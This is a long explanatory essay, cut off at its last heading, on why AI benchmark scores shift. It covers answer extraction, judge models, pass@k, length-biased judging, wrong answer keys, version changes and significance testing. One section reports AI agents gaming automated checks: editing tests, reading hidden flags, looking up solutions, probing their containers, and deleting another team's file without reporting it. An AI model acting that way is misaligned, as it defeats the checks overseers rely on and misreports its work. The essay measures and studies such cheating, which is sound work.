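Longer reasoning and remembered answers raise a score by changing what the model writes. Scoring begins after the model has finished writing, so a new scoring rule can raise or lower the score of replies saved months ago. Anyone who sees only the old and new scores could mistake the difference for a change in the model.

### One saved reply, four decisions

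Suppose a model solves the problem about Janet's ducks, corrects a slip in its working along the way, and ends with "ANSWER: $18.00 a day". The answer key contains only "18". The scorer has to find the answer in the reply, decide whether it matches the key, assign a mark, and combine that mark with those from other attempts. At each step, one reasonable choice gives credit and another doesn't.

| Step | Gives credit | Gives no credit |
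|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Take the last number in the reply | Accept only a bare number after the label |
| Equivalence | Compare values: 18.00 equals 18 | Compare characters: "18.00" is not "18" |
| Marking | Mark the final answer | Require every line of working to be right |
| Averaging | Count the problem if any of five attempts is right | Count it only if all five are right |

The last row assumes that another attempt failed. If one reply in ten looked like this, moving from the first column to the second could lower a model's score by ten points.

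A scorer can also record more than two outcomes. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) allows for separate categories such as correct, partly correct, formatting error and refusal. If 70 of 100 replies are right, 20 are wrong and 10 have the right value in the wrong format, strict scoring gives 70% and lenient scoring gives 80%. Publishing all three counts lets readers calculate both scores.

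### Finding and matching the answer

*Intelligence Benchmarking* describes how Artificial Analysis, a company that tests many developers' models, scores multiple-choice answers. The prompt asks for a last line such as "Answer: A". If the scorer can't find that line, it tries eight other patterns in turn. It always takes the last match, so that a model can correct itself.

The extra patterns recover badly formatted answers, but they can also pick up the wrong letter. One of them looks for the words "answer is" and takes the next letter. If the scorer applied it literally to "the answer is definitely C", it would take the "d" from "definitely" and presumably record option D. The scorer never uses this rule on a model that always writes the requested last line. A new model could therefore gain points over an old one just by following the format more reliably.

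When a question has no fixed options, the scorer must check whether the reply is equivalent to the correct answer. For the AIME 2025 competition problems, Artificial Analysis used a symbolic mathematics program, with a language model as a backup. The backup's prompt, which OpenAI wrote, accepts "72 degrees" for "72". But in another of its examples, 3245/5 and 649 don't match, although they are equal, because the model may make only trivial simplifications. A mathematics program would normally reduce the fraction, so a reply that ends in 3245/5 could be right under one checker and wrong under the other.

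When a model does the checking, its mistakes also enter the score. If *a* is the true share of correct answers, *m* is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and *w* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then:

measured score = *a* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*) × *w*

Suppose an old judge rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones, and a new judge makes each mistake 1% of the time. A model with a true score of 60% would score 57.8% with the old judge and 59.8% with the new one. A model with a true score of 10% would fall from 11.3% to 10.8%. The gap between them would widen by 2.5 points, although neither model had changed.

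Evaluators routinely switch judge models. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge for Humanity's Last Exam. It chose the new judge after comparing its decisions with people's. That is a good reason to switch, but it doesn't make the old and new scores comparable. McFadyen and colleagues used a third judge, GPT-4o mini, for their tests on the same benchmark. Rescoring the old saved responses with the new judge would show how much of a difference in scores comes from the judge.

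### Small gains that become large ones

Many tasks, like the Tower of Hanoi, count as solved only if every step is right. With ten steps, and the same independent chance *p* of getting each one right, the share of tasks solved is *p*¹⁰:

| Accuracy per step | Tasks with all ten steps right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 98% | 82% |

Improving accuracy from 90% to 98% per step raises the all-correct rate by 47 points. Giving credit for each step would show a gain of eight points from the same replies. But at the low end, a big improvement from 50% to 70% per step barely changes the all-correct rate.

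In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to "emergent abilities", tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the choice of metric could explain many of these jumps. They took GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems and counted how many tokens were wrong, instead of requiring the whole answer to match. On the same outputs, the sudden jump became a steady improvement with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics: exact matching, and a multiple-choice score that gave credit only if the model rated the right option highest.

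"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" does not claim that emergent abilities are impossible. A jump in exact matches can matter to a user, since a telephone number with one wrong digit is useless. But the jump is poor evidence that larger models have acquired a new way of reasoning, because a steady reduction in errors would produce the same curve.

The same effect appears in current benchmarks. GDP.pdf tests whether models can answer questions about long professional documents. Its 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria in total, about 13 each, and a judge model checks each criterion separately. The headline score is the share of attempts that meet every criterion for the task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a top score of 33%, by a model called Muse Wonder Full, when it announced version 5 of its Intelligence Index.

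When a task passes only if every criterion is met, a model can fail most tasks while meeting most of the criteria. With 13 independent criteria per task, a model would score 33% if it met each criterion about 92% of the time, and 59% if it improved to 96%. Failures probably cluster on the harder tasks, in which case the model's real rate per criterion is lower than 92%. Artificial Analysis also reports the average share of criteria met, which shows how close the failed attempts came.

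The way a test scores wrong answers can reverse a ranking. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, has a net score in which correct answers add points, wrong answers subtract them and declined questions don't count. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another declines 35 and gets 55 of the rest right. The first has higher accuracy, 60% to 55%, but with one point added or subtracted per answer, the second has the higher net score, 45 to 20.

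### Several attempts at one problem

Evaluators often run a model several times on each problem. If one success is enough, a model with a 30% chance per independent attempt has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving a problem within five attempts. Researchers call this measure pass@5, or pass@*k* for *k* attempts, and call the success rate on a single attempt pass@1. A stricter measure counts a problem only if every attempt succeeds. These two hypothetical models show how much the choice can affect a comparison:

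| Model | One attempt | Any of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Has a 30% chance on every problem | 30% | 83% | 0.2% |

Depending on the scoring rule, the second model looks half as good as the first, much better, or useless. It would be the better choice for someone who can recognise a correct answer, but the worse one for someone who has to act on the first reply. The 83% also depends on the attempts being independent. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, each new submission depended on the earlier ones, so the same calculation would not predict the gain.

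*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies all three kinds of measure to questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts, arranged in groups of four related prompts. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, and all five reached 100% when one success in a group was enough. They averaged 85.8% when every attempt in a group had to succeed.

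Kelly and colleagues take the drop as a sign of poor reliability that isn't visible in ordinary scores. It is also close to what you would calculate from the ordinary score, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time. So the strict score adds little information about these models' abilities, but it does show how a 3% error rate affects someone who needs every answer in a series to be right.

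Hariri and colleagues argue that pass@*k* is also a poor basis for ranking models, because it varies a lot when there are few problems or attempts. They ran 11 models 80 times on each problem in four mathematics competitions and counted the attempts needed for the rankings to settle. On one competition, rankings by average accuracy settled after about 44 attempts, and rankings by the pass@*k* measures after about 70. On another, the figures were 27 and 49. On the two AIME sets, the pass@*k* rankings often hadn't settled after 80 attempts.

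The comparison favours average accuracy to some extent, because the ranking they treated as correct was the one that average accuracy gave after all 80 attempts. A pass@*k* ranking may differ from it because it measures something else, as the two hypothetical models show. Still, the warning about noise is sound. Hariri and colleagues recommend reporting a range around each score and not declaring a winner while the ranges overlap. They also estimate the probability that a ranking is right from the gap between two scores and the standard deviation of each:

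*z* = gap ÷ √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)

If two scores differ by five points and each has a standard deviation of three points, *z* is 1.18, which corresponds to a probability of about 88%.

Multiple attempts also make token counts harder to interpret. A pass@5 score uses the reasoning from five attempts. If a table gives that score next to the average number of tokens per attempt, the model seems to need only a fifth of the reasoning that the score required.

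### Judges that prefer longer answers

Open-ended requests, such as drafting a letter or explaining a disease, have no answer key, so many evaluators have a judge model compare two replies and pick the better one, then report how often each model wins. Judge models tend to pick longer replies. A longer reply may be better because it covers more of what the user wanted, but it can also win just by looking thorough.

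The best-known demonstration is in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), by Yann Dubois, Balázs Galambosi and colleagues. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares each model's replies to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, which was then a version of GPT-4. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* reports that when the baseline model was told to be brief or to go into detail, the model's win rate against its own normal replies ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. Only the prompt had changed, so a developer could have moved a model up the ranking by adding one line to it.

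Their correction works in two steps:

1. Fit a statistical model to the judge's decisions, in which the chance of winning depends on which model wrote the reply, how difficult the instruction is and how much longer one reply is than the other.
2. Set the difference in length to zero and recalculate the chance of winning.

The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. If a model wins 65% of its comparisons, its log-odds are ln(0.65 ÷ 0.35), or 0.62. Suppose the fitted statistical model attributes 0.5 of that to longer replies. The remaining 0.12 corresponds to a win rate of 53%, so most of the apparent lead came from longer replies.

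After the correction, the range for the brief and detailed versions narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The ranking's correlation with one based on people's votes also rose slightly, from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the correction removes more bias than merit, at least on average, though it can still penalise a model whose extra paragraphs were useful. The figures come from a 2024 judge, so they don't show how strongly judges in late 2026 prefer longer answers.

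Evaluators now often use several judges. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Artificial Analysis draws the judge for each comparison from a panel of three models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce the advantage a judge might give models from its own family. A panel doesn't correct a bias that all its members share, and they could well share a preference for longer responses.

Length control applies only to the reply that the judge sees. If two models each return 300 visible tokens, the length difference is zero and the correction does nothing, even if one model used 200 hidden reasoning tokens and the other 20,000. A length-controlled win rate is therefore not a comparison at equal reasoning effort.

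The correction can treat the same reasoning differently depending on where the model writes it. Instruct models such as the ones Marie tested write thousands of tokens of reasoning in the visible reply. If a judge prefers that reply, the correction reduces the credit for the win. A reasoning model could write the same reasoning in hidden tokens, return a short, polished answer, and keep full credit for a win.

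### Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

A model that gives the right answer to a question with a wrong key gets no credit. If a share *e* of the keys is wrong and the model never happens to match a wrong one, then:

measured score = *a* × (1 − *e*)

If 10% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that can answer 80% of the questions scores 72%, and one that can answer 20% scores 18%. Even a perfect model would score only 90% until the keys are corrected. When the benchmark's makers correct them, the strong model gains eight points and the weak one gains two. The correction therefore raises the best models' scores most and makes them appear to pull ahead.

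A judge model usually can't correct errors in the answer key. The grading prompt for Humanity's Last Exam instructs the judge to check only whether a response matches the official answer, without solving the problem or arguing for a different answer. This keeps the judge from replacing an expert's answer with its own mistake, but the judge also marks a correct response wrong whenever the expert made the mistake. A response that matches an incorrect official answer is suspicious, because the model may have seen the key in training.

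In programming benchmarks, the equivalent fault is a test that rejects working code, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Working code can also fail because of how the test is run. Until September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave programs in SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, 60 seconds to run. It then raised the limit to 300 seconds and ran each script in isolation so that correct but slow code would no longer fail. It regraded the results under a new version number, which meant a model's marks could change even though its programs were the same.

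Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes Terminal-Bench 2.1 as the same 89 command-line tasks as version 2.0, with repairs to the environments and instructions so that scores reflect what agents can do. The evaluator has to run the models again rather than rescore saved outputs, because a model might have acted differently in a working environment. A later listing by Artificial Analysis has the same 66 tasks as Terminal-Bench 4.0 with updated verifiers, the programs that decide whether a task has succeeded. Here, an evaluator who kept the final state of each run could apply the new verifiers to it.

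### Humanity's Last Exam and HLE-Diamond

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam with questions from experts in many fields, and it has had several versions since. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* introduced 3,000 questions. According to Scale AI, reviewers later removed questions that were easy to find through a web search and replaced some of them with questions from a reserve. By May 2025, the set had 2,500 questions.

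| Version | Questions | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 3,000 | Text and images |
| May 2025 revision | 2,500 | Text and images |
| Artificial Analysis' former test | 2,158 | Text only |
| McFadyen and colleagues' sample | 100 | No multiple-choice questions |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions, 272 of them with images |

The headline figures seem to form a neat upward trend. When Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) first appeared, Scale AI reported that models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. Claude Fable 5 later had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, with 55.5%. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond.

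The first rise is far too large for scoring changes to explain, so models did get better at these questions. The last 12.5 points may instead reflect a change in the questions. HLE-Diamond is a cleaned and refined subset of a thousand of the original questions. If the cleaning removed wrong answer keys, it should raise the scores of strong models, and the subset may also be easier or harder than the full set. Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

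The images alone can change a score considerably. Artificial Analysis sends only the text of the 272 image questions to models that can't read images, but still counts those questions. If such a model answered half of the 728 text questions correctly and none of the image questions, it would score 36%, compared with 50% on a text-only test of the same difficulty.

The balance between reasoning and knowledge also affects both the level and the gap between models:

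| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

Opus 5.5's four-point lead over GPT-6 Astra comes entirely from the knowledge questions. If 70% of the questions had been about reasoning, the same accuracy on each type of question would have given Opus 5.5 72% and GPT-6 Astra about 70%. A reader who took the overall score as a measure of reasoning would wrongly conclude that the models differed on the reasoning questions.

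Published scores mix these versions. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticizes other leaderboards for often putting scores on the full set beside scores on the text-only part, and says many of them leave out models using tools. Zoom has an interest in the matter because it competes on this benchmark, but the criticism is easy to verify from the table of versions. The simplest way to relate scores on two versions is to run the same models on both with the same settings. If Opus 5.5 scored ten points higher on HLE-Diamond than on the old text-only set, a ten-point rise from an older model's score on the old set to a newer model's score on HLE-Diamond would be no evidence of progress.

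Evaluators can also make a benchmark harder on purpose. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics problems. For its index, Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts, and GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the other 40. If the model also solved all 30 dropped problems, it would score 84% on the full set. Dropping them makes the best models easier to tell apart, but it would also lower the same model's score by 12 points.

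Indexes that combine many benchmarks have the same problem. The best open-weight model, meaning one that developers release for others to download and run, was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index and 12 points behind in version 5. However, the version 5 figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was not yet available to download. The best models that were available trailed the leader by 26 points. Version 5 added some tests, dropped others and changed how much each one counts, so the gap could have grown from 3 points to 12 without any change in the models. Version 5 may well be the better measure, since 60% of it now rests on private questions or answers, which reduces the risk of contamination. If so, the old index understated the gap, and the increase is a correction rather than a sign that open models have recently slowed down.

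### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, can pass an automated check without doing what the check was meant to measure. It might edit the tests, find the answer in a file it wasn't supposed to read, or look up the solution online. Researchers call this reward hacking. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the narrower term "solution contamination" for an agent that solves a test task with information it would not have in a realistic setting.

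In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests. One of them, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further results:

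| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A check that measured only free space would have passed this run. Gray Swan's definition covers such damage as well as tampering with a scorer, so its rates include more than the runs in which an agent fooled a test.

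The differences at the top of the table are uncertain. The range around Opus 5.5's 4.1% runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score. The gap between these models and the bottom two is much too wide to be due to chance. But nobody can use these rates to work out how much to deduct from a score on another benchmark, because the opportunity to cheat depends on the task. A model that cheats in half of Gray Swan's scenarios would have little opportunity to cheat on a written physics exam with no tools.

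To find out how much cheating has raised a particular score, someone has to go through the runs. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, did this for 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Each model attempted each task under three different prompts, and Kouremetis audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary prompt, the results were:

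| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Runs that passed the automated check | 41.5% |
| Runs that passed without cheating | 26.1% |
| Share of passes that involved cheating | 37.1% |

The audit lowered the scores of finished runs by more than 15 points. Some models' scores had been up to five times too high. The agents had searched the internet for published solutions, read flags from the evaluation system's files and probed the software container they were running in. The corrected scores may slightly understate the agents' ability, since an agent that looked up a flag might have found it legitimately if it had kept trying.

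Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% with earlier audits, including one in which NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from a related benchmark, Cybench. But the 37.1% is a share of successful runs, while NIST's figure is a share of all logs. Kouremetis's comparable figure is about 15%, still some 50 times NIST's. Differences in models, tasks and web access could explain part of the gap. NIST also warns that its method can miss cases and that its figures depend on the tool it used to review transcripts.

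The strictest anti-cheating prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some anti-cheating prompts. The agents also moved from searching the web to probing the evaluation system. If an evaluator added such a prompt between two rounds of testing, the pass rate could fall even though the models' hacking skills were unchanged.

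The wording of instructions can also encourage cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among agents that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat. If an evaluation allows multiple attempts and agents can read one another's submissions, the attempts are no longer independent, and one cheat can produce many passes.

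UK AISI defines cheating as going outside the scope of a task or doing something the rules prohibit. It used a model to review complete records of its cybersecurity tests, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the reviewing model can miss cases. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the findings (茄子, 2026), gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. These rates include failed attempts. The Institute checks its published results by hand so that cheating doesn't affect them.

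The same report adds that neither asking the models whether they had cheated nor reading their chains of thought caught every case. An outside evaluator who sees only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it, must rely on the record of what the agent did. That record is often enough, because a web search for the solution or a command that opens a forbidden file appears in it whether or not the model wrote down its reasons.

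Some benchmarks now penalize rule-breaking in the score itself. In FrontierCode 2.0, a test of changes to real software projects, an attempt scores zero if a scanner flags the agent for looking up the solution. In Artificial Analysis' version of AutomationBench, which tests office tasks in simulated business applications, an agent scores zero on a task if it breaks a rule, however many of the task's goals it achieved. Adding such penalties to an existing benchmark would lower the scores of models that cheat, and if a chart didn't account for the change, those models would appear to have gotten worse at the task.

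## How can these effects be separated in one comparison?

When a new model outscores an old one, the gap may come from some combination of a different scorer, more reasoning, memorized answers and greater ability. An evaluator can separate these effects by removing the differences one at a time and recording how much of the gap remains. This requires the old model's saved outputs, access to both models and a fresh test set.

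### Taking apart an 18-point gap

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer reports that its old model scored 62% on 500 public mathematics problems and that its new model scores 80%. An evaluator investigates in three steps:

1. The evaluator re-scores the old model's saved outputs with the new model's scorer. The old scorer had rejected some correct answers over their format, so the score rises to 66%.
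2. The evaluator reruns the old model with the new model's token budget, which covers reasoning and answer tokens. It now scores 73%.
3. The evaluator gives both models 500 fresh problems of matched difficulty, with the same scorer and budget. The old model scores 70% and the new one 74%.

| Comparison | Old model | New model | Gap | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 62% | 80% | 18 | – |
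| Same scorer | 66% | 80% | 14 | 4 |
| Same scorer and budget | 73% | 80% | 7 | 7 |
| Same scorer and budget, fresh problems | 70% | 74% | 4 | 3 |

Scoring therefore accounts for 4 of the 18 points and the token budget for 7. Another 3 reflect the new model's larger lead on the public problems than on the fresh ones. The remaining 4 are its lead on the fresh problems.

Before raising the budget, the evaluator should rerun the old model at its original budget. If the result isn't close to 66%, the provider may have changed the model or the harness may work differently, and the 7 points would include the effect of that difference too.

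On the fresh problems, the new model's score fell 6 points and the old model's fell 3. If the fresh set is slightly harder for both, the extra difficulty lowers both scores and mostly cancels out in the comparison. The new model may have fallen further because it remembered more of the public answers. But its extra 3-point drop measures only the difference in recall between the models, since the gap between their scores wouldn't have changed if memory had helped both equally.

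### Why the order of the steps matters

The evaluator changed the scorer first, then the budget, then the model. Another order could divide the same 18 points differently, because the effect of one change can depend on the others. A fully crossed design reveals this by testing every combination. These are the (also invented) results on the public problems:

| Model and budget | Old scorer | New scorer |
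|---|---|---|
| Old model, old budget | 62% | 66% |
| Old model, new budget | 67% | 73% |
| New model, old budget | 68% | 70% |
| New model, new budget | 78% | 80% |

The new scorer adds 4 points to the old model at the old budget and 6 at the new one, perhaps because the model now gets more problems right but still writes many answers in a format the old scorer rejects. The difference between the two effects is called an interaction:

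interaction = 73 − 67 − 66 + 62 = 2 points

The interaction between the model and the budget is larger. With the new scorer, the larger budget adds 7 points to the old model's score and 10 to the new model's. If the evaluator had changed the model before the budget, they would have attributed 4 points to the model and 10 to the budget, instead of 7 to each.

*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the same problem in forecasting. The inputs' shares add up to the whole gap in any order, but changing the order can materially change each share. Averaging an input's share over all possible orders gives its Shapley value, which doesn't depend on the order. Over the six orders here, the averages are about 3.3 points for scoring, 7.8 for the budget and 6.8 for the model. The full table is more useful than these averages because it also shows that the new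 model benefits more from a larger budget.

Testing every combination of these three changes requires only one new run, with the new model at the old budget. Both scorers can mark the same outputs, so the eight scores need only four sets of answers, and the evaluator already has three.

Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, used saved outputs in this way. Their systems had to judge whether a claim was true and submit the evidence, and got credit only if both were right. A better source of evidence raised the average score by 9.61 points. When they replaced the evidence first and the answers second, the evidence accounted for 7.92 points and the answers for 1.69. In the reverse order, the figures were 9.08 and 0.53. Evidence accounts for most of the gain either way, but the answers' share is about three times as large when the evidence is replaced first.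 They caution that such figures divide up a change in score and don't establish what caused a change in reasoning.

An interaction can also be larger than a change's average effect. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) crossed models, benchmarks and scaffolds (the software around a model), producing 60,112 results. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark was 3.2 times the scaffold's main effect. A scaffold that makes almost no difference on average may therefore matter a great deal on one benchmark.

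Crossing every factor is expensive with many prompts, judges and repeats. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) recommends a small crossed pilot to find which factors matter. In one safety test, using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error, a measure of a score's uncertainty, by 49% at nine times the original cost. A full design with more prompts and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

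### Testing the last four points

The four-point lead on fresh problems could be luck, since another 500 problems would give somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for checking this. If each model had answered a separate sample of *n* problems, the standard error of the difference would be:

SE = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*)

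With scores of 0.70 and 0.74 and 500 problems each, the standard error of the difference is 2.84 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 4-point estimate, from −1.6 to 9.6 points. It includes zero, so the new model may be no better.

But both models answered the same problems, and the evaluator has the result for each one:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
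|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 325 | 25 |
| Old model wrong | 45 | 105 |

The models differ on only 70 problems. If *b* is the number that only the new model got right and *c* is the number that only the old one did, the paired standard error is:

SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n* = √(70 − 0.8) ÷ 500 = 1.66 points

The interval is now 4 ± 3.3 points, or about 0.7 to 7.3. The new model is probably better on problems like these, though its lead could be less than a point. Pairing helps because many of the same problems are hard for both models, so much of the luck in choosing the problems affects both scores.

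Seventy disagreements is a fairly favourable number. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is a model's accuracy. For models near 72%, that implies about 100 disagreements in 500 problems and an interval of about ±3.9 percentage points, which would only just exclude zero. Evaluators should publish the result for each problem, because readers can't calculate the paired interval from two accuracy percentages.

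The 3 points attributed to the public problems are less certain than the last 4 because they are a difference between two leads. If the public lead has the same paired error as the fresh one, the interval is 3 ± 4.6, so the new model may have had no extra help from memory. The evaluator would need about 2,400 problems in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference.

Comparing many models also makes it more likely that some pair will appear to differ by chance. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, at least one pair appeared to differ in about 19% of simulations. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.8% for six. If the two models were equally good, a split at least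 as uneven as 45 to 25 would occur about 2% of the time. That is low enough to be convincing for a single planned comparison, but it misses the 0.8% threshold for a comparison picked out of six.

### Repeated runs and related questions

A model may answer the same problem correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Averaging several runs reduces this noise but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems. With *K* runs of each model:

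SE = √((*Q* + *R* ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*)

*Q* is the variance across problems in the true difference between the two models, and *R* is their combined run-to-run variance. In the example, they add up to 0.138. If *Q* is 0.048 and *R* is 0.090, five runs would narrow the interval from ±3.3 to ±2.3 points, but more runs could never narrow it below ±1.9.

The evaluator should average each problem's runs before calculating the interval. Treating five answers to each of 500 problems as answers to 2,500 separate problems would give ±1.5, which is narrower than the interval would be even with unlimited runs of each problem. Making the model's choice of tokens less random isn't a safe way to reduce the noise. Miller warns that it changes the model's behaviour and can turn run-to-run noise into differences between questions, which averaging runs can't remove.

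Wang found that in paired comparisons, run-to-run noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions, so repeating runs is often worthwhile. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of single runs needs a gap of about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing and averaging over repeated runs together reduce the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

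An error bar based only on variation between runs is incomplete. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. With five runs, the example's interval would be about ±1.2 for the benchmark's own questions and about ±2.3 for the wider population, which is the interval a claim about mathematical ability needs.

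The formulas so far also assume that the problems are independent. If the fresh set contains 100 templates with five versions of each, a model that fails one version will often fail the others. The clustered standard error allows for this:

SE = √(sum over clusters of (sum of (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*) in the cluster)²) ÷ *n*

Here *d*ᵢ is 1 if only the new model solves problem *i*, −1 if only the old one does and 0 otherwise, and *d̄* is the average of these values. If the values within a template have a correlation of 0.25, the variance doubles and the interval becomes 4 ± 4.6, which includes zero. Miller found a larger effect on DROP, a test with thousands of questions about 588 passages, where the clustered standard error of a single model's score was about three times the ordinary one.

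None of these intervals accounts for error from the choice of judge or prompt. In Messing's safety and political ideology tests, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that accounted for such choices. Adding questions doesn't remove this error, because the same judge scores every question.

### Estimating missing token counts

The comparison also assumes that both models had the same budget. An evaluator can't confirm this if the provider's records omit hidden reasoning, but token totals, charges and response times give rough evidence.

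Totals are the best place to start. In *Nous Research's Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, the researchers found that some reported reasoning counts covered only a rewritten version of the reasoning, while others exceeded the length of the whole completion. When a count failed their checks and the reasoning text was unavailable, they estimated it from the billed total:

reasoning tokens ≈ completion tokens − answer length in characters ÷ 3.1

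For a record with 5,000 completion tokens and a 930-character answer, the formula gives about 4,700 reasoning tokens. If the completion total leaves out reasoning, as in some of Google's records, the formula fails and gives a figure near zero. The figure of 3.1 characters per token is also only an average, and varies with the tokenizer and the kind of text.

Token totals from different providers may not be comparable. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), a test of agents that look up financial data, the median was about 75,000 tokens for Claude configurations, 28,000 for OpenAI's and 9,000 for Google's. The researchers attribute the differences to how providers report thinking tokens.

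Differences between tokenizers are easier to correct. *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* (2025) recounts a model's visible text with another model's tokenizer, then scales the hidden count by the ratio of the new visible count to the old. If 300 visible tokens become 330, then 6,000 hidden tokens become 6,600. This assumes the ratio is the same for hidden reasoning as for visible text, which may be wrong if the hidden reasoning contains more equations or abbreviations.

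Charges can provide a second estimate:

output tokens = (charge − cost of input) ÷ price per output token

Suppose a request costs $0.062, of which $0.002 is for input, and output costs $10 per million tokens. The remaining $0.06 covers 6,000 output tokens, so if the visible answer is 400 tokens, the other 5,600 were for reasoning. Discounts, tool fees and failed calls can distort this estimate. The bill also isn't independent proof, because the provider controls the evidence behind it, as Hoque and colleagues point out.

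Some published times, like cost estimates based on token counts, can't be used to detect missing tokens. *Artificial Analysis' Benchmarking Methodology* defines its time per task as tokens divided by the model's usual output speed, so the time will be too low if the count omits reasoning.

Measured response time avoids that circularity, but it depends on much more than the number of tokens. *Time Will Tell* (2024) found a correlation of at least 0.987 between response time and token count on local machines, but only 0.370 for GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. The paper suggests that the service may have used techniques that generate tokens faster at some times than at others. Queues and parallel attempts can also change the response time without a matching change in the number of tokens. A 40-second wait for a six-word answer is therefore a good reason to suspect hidden reasoning, but it doesn't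 reliably show how many tokens the model used.

### Comparing at matched cost

An evaluator who can't match tokens may still be able to give each model the same amount of money to spend per problem. The total should count every call, including failed attempts and calls used to choose between answers. As with token budgets, the evaluator should report actual spending as well as the limit.

Comparing models at equal cost is useful to a customer, but it doesn't equalise reasoning. A model with half the price per token gets twice as many tokens, and a price cut can change the result without any change in the model. In mathematics, Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with a vote among three answers per problem, solved 50 of 60 problems at $0.144 each at peak prices. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one answer per problem, at $0.103 each, so it was more accurate and cheaper. At half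 price, DeepSeek's cost fell to $0.072, which made it a reasonable choice for someone willing to accept more mistakes.

### Reporting bounds

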